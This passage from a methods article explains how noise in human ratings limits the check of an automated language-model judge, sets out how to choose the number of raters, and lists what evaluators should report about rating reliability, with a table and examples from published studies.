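When each output has its own raters, the usual large-sample formula gives the best number of raters per output as about 1 + 1/reliability. That is 2.6 for the simulation's main ICC of 0.64 and 4.3 for the flattery ratings. If the flattery team spread 200 ratings evenly, the interval would be about 0.36 wide with 100 outputs, 0.30 with 50 and 0.35 with 20. These differences are small enough that the number of raters can be chosen on practical grounds. Jorgensen and colleagues advised using fewer young people and larger teams of raters than precision alone would suggest, because few young people were available.

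### Checking an automated judge against people

Many evaluators collect human ratings to check an automated judge, often by correlating its scores with people's. Noise in the human ratings limits this correlation, as the correction for attenuation implies. If one person rates all the outputs, a rating has a reliability of 0.35 for ranking them, so even a judge that recovered every true score would correlate with that person's ratings at only √0.35 = 0.59. Averaging several people's ratings raises the limit.

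| People who rate every output | Reliability of their average | Highest expected correlation with a judge | Typical gap between their average and a perfect judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.94 points |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.55 points |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.31 points |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 points |

A judge with a correlation of 0.55 is therefore nearly perfect if the team compared it with one person's ratings, but mediocre if the team compared it with the average of 20 people's ratings. To estimate a judge's correlation with the true scores, the team can divide the observed correlation by the limit. The result is only as certain as the estimate of reliability. For example, if a judge's correlation with one person's ratings is 0.45, its estimated correlation with the true scores is 0.76 if reliability is 0.35 and 0.64 if reliability is 0.50. If reliability is 0.20,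 the estimate is 1.01, which is impossible for a correlation.

Agreement between two people is a much lower standard than this limit. Two people's flattery ratings correlate at 0.35, so a judge that correlates with one person at 0.35 does as well as a second person, but a perfect judge would reach 0.59. *Counting on Consensus* also cites a warning against treating agreement between people as a strict upper limit for models.

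The limit applies only if the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters'. A judge trained on one person's ratings could learn that person's lasting reactions and correlate with their new ratings at up to √0.65 = 0.80. This is a success if the team wants to predict that person's opinion. If the team wants to know what people in general find flattering, it should test the judge on ratings from people whose ratings were not used in training.

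Human error also increases the average distance between a judge's scores and people's. Broukhim and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average ratings of about nine people by 14.29 points for text and 12.27 for audio, on a scale from 1 to 100. Part of each difference is error in the human averages, so the judge was probably closer to the true scores than to those averages. The standard error of the human averages would show how much closer, and would help determine whether the model was worse at judging text or the readers' averages were noisier.

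In some evaluations, disagreement between people is part of what a language-model judge should reproduce. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares panels of language models with the full distribution of human labels for each text. Averaging those labels would discard the information the judges are supposed to match.

### What to report

A reader needs enough information to tell what the scores can be used for and to work out how reliable they would be in a different design. The example column describes the mixed design.

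| What to report | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Object of measurement | Single outputs of one chatbot | It determines which variance counts as signal |
| Exact wording and scale | "How flattering is this reply?", 1 to 7, with the label of every point | Another wording or scale could give a different ranking |
| Design | How the team chose outputs and raters, who rated what, in which order, and how long before the repeats | It determines which sources of error the analysis can separate |
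| Variance components | Outputs 0.60, severity 0.30, personal reactions 0.50, residual 0.60 | Readers can calculate the reliability of other designs |
| A named coefficient with its interval | ICC(A,1) = 0.30, interval 0.16 to 0.46 | The type of coefficient and the size of the study can change the conclusion |
| Standard error of measurement | 1.18 points for one rating | It shows the error in scale points and depends less on which outputs the team chose |
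| Prior and sensitivity check | The priors for all variances, and the coefficient under a narrower and a wider prior | Readers can see whether the result comes from the data or from the prior |
| What the team did not vary | One wording, one language, raters from one country | The coefficient doesn't cover these sources of error |

The reliability coefficient should describe the scores the team uses. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) reports a reliability of 0.590 for a single rating in WordSim, a word-similarity benchmark. The Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.95 for the average of 13 ratings. Reporting only 0.590 would make a dataset of these averages look far noisier than it is, while reporting only 0.95 would mislead anyone who plans to use one rater. Evaluators who expect others to reuse their question should report both.

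If a different prior changes the results a lot in the sensitivity check, the team should collect more repeated ratings instead of searching for a better prior. Ten Hove and colleagues note that the choice between weakly informative priors affected the accuracy of ICC estimates much less than design features such as the number of raters per subject did.

Published guidance covers much of this list. *Counting on Consensus* recommends reporting confidence intervals, the rater design, missing data, how common each label is, and the spread of labels as well as their agreement. It also recommends documenting raters' backgrounds, training, pay and time limits, which belong under "design" in the table. Tight deadlines, for example, may inflate agreement by leading raters to the same superficial judgement. But its advice centres on agreement coefficients. Without the variance components, readers can't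 convert these coefficients into scale points or apply them to another design.

*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a one-page card that describes what an evaluation measures, how, with whom, over what period, and how the researchers validated it. The paper uses the card to review 39 systems that combine a language model with a user interface. The validation question covers both reliability and validity, but evaluators can answer it without estimating either. The example card describes a study in which 12 journalists tried a writing tool and rated it, and the only validation it lists is that the researchers varied the order of the tools. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show how consistent the journalists' ratings were.

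The recent medical study *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* is an example of more complete reporting. It gives the ICC for one rater and for the average of three, with intervals, for each of six qualities. For relevance, the ICC was 0.154 for one rater and 0.353 for the average of three, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.55 for the average. For overall quality, the average of three had an ICC of 0.768. A single coefficient pooled across qualities would have hidden this difference.

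The study calls its comparisons between models provisional for the three qualities on which even the three-rater average had an ICC below 0.50. The ICC is the wrong basis for this caution, because a difference between averages can be clear even when raters hardly agree on individual answers, as the diabetes study in the previous section showed.
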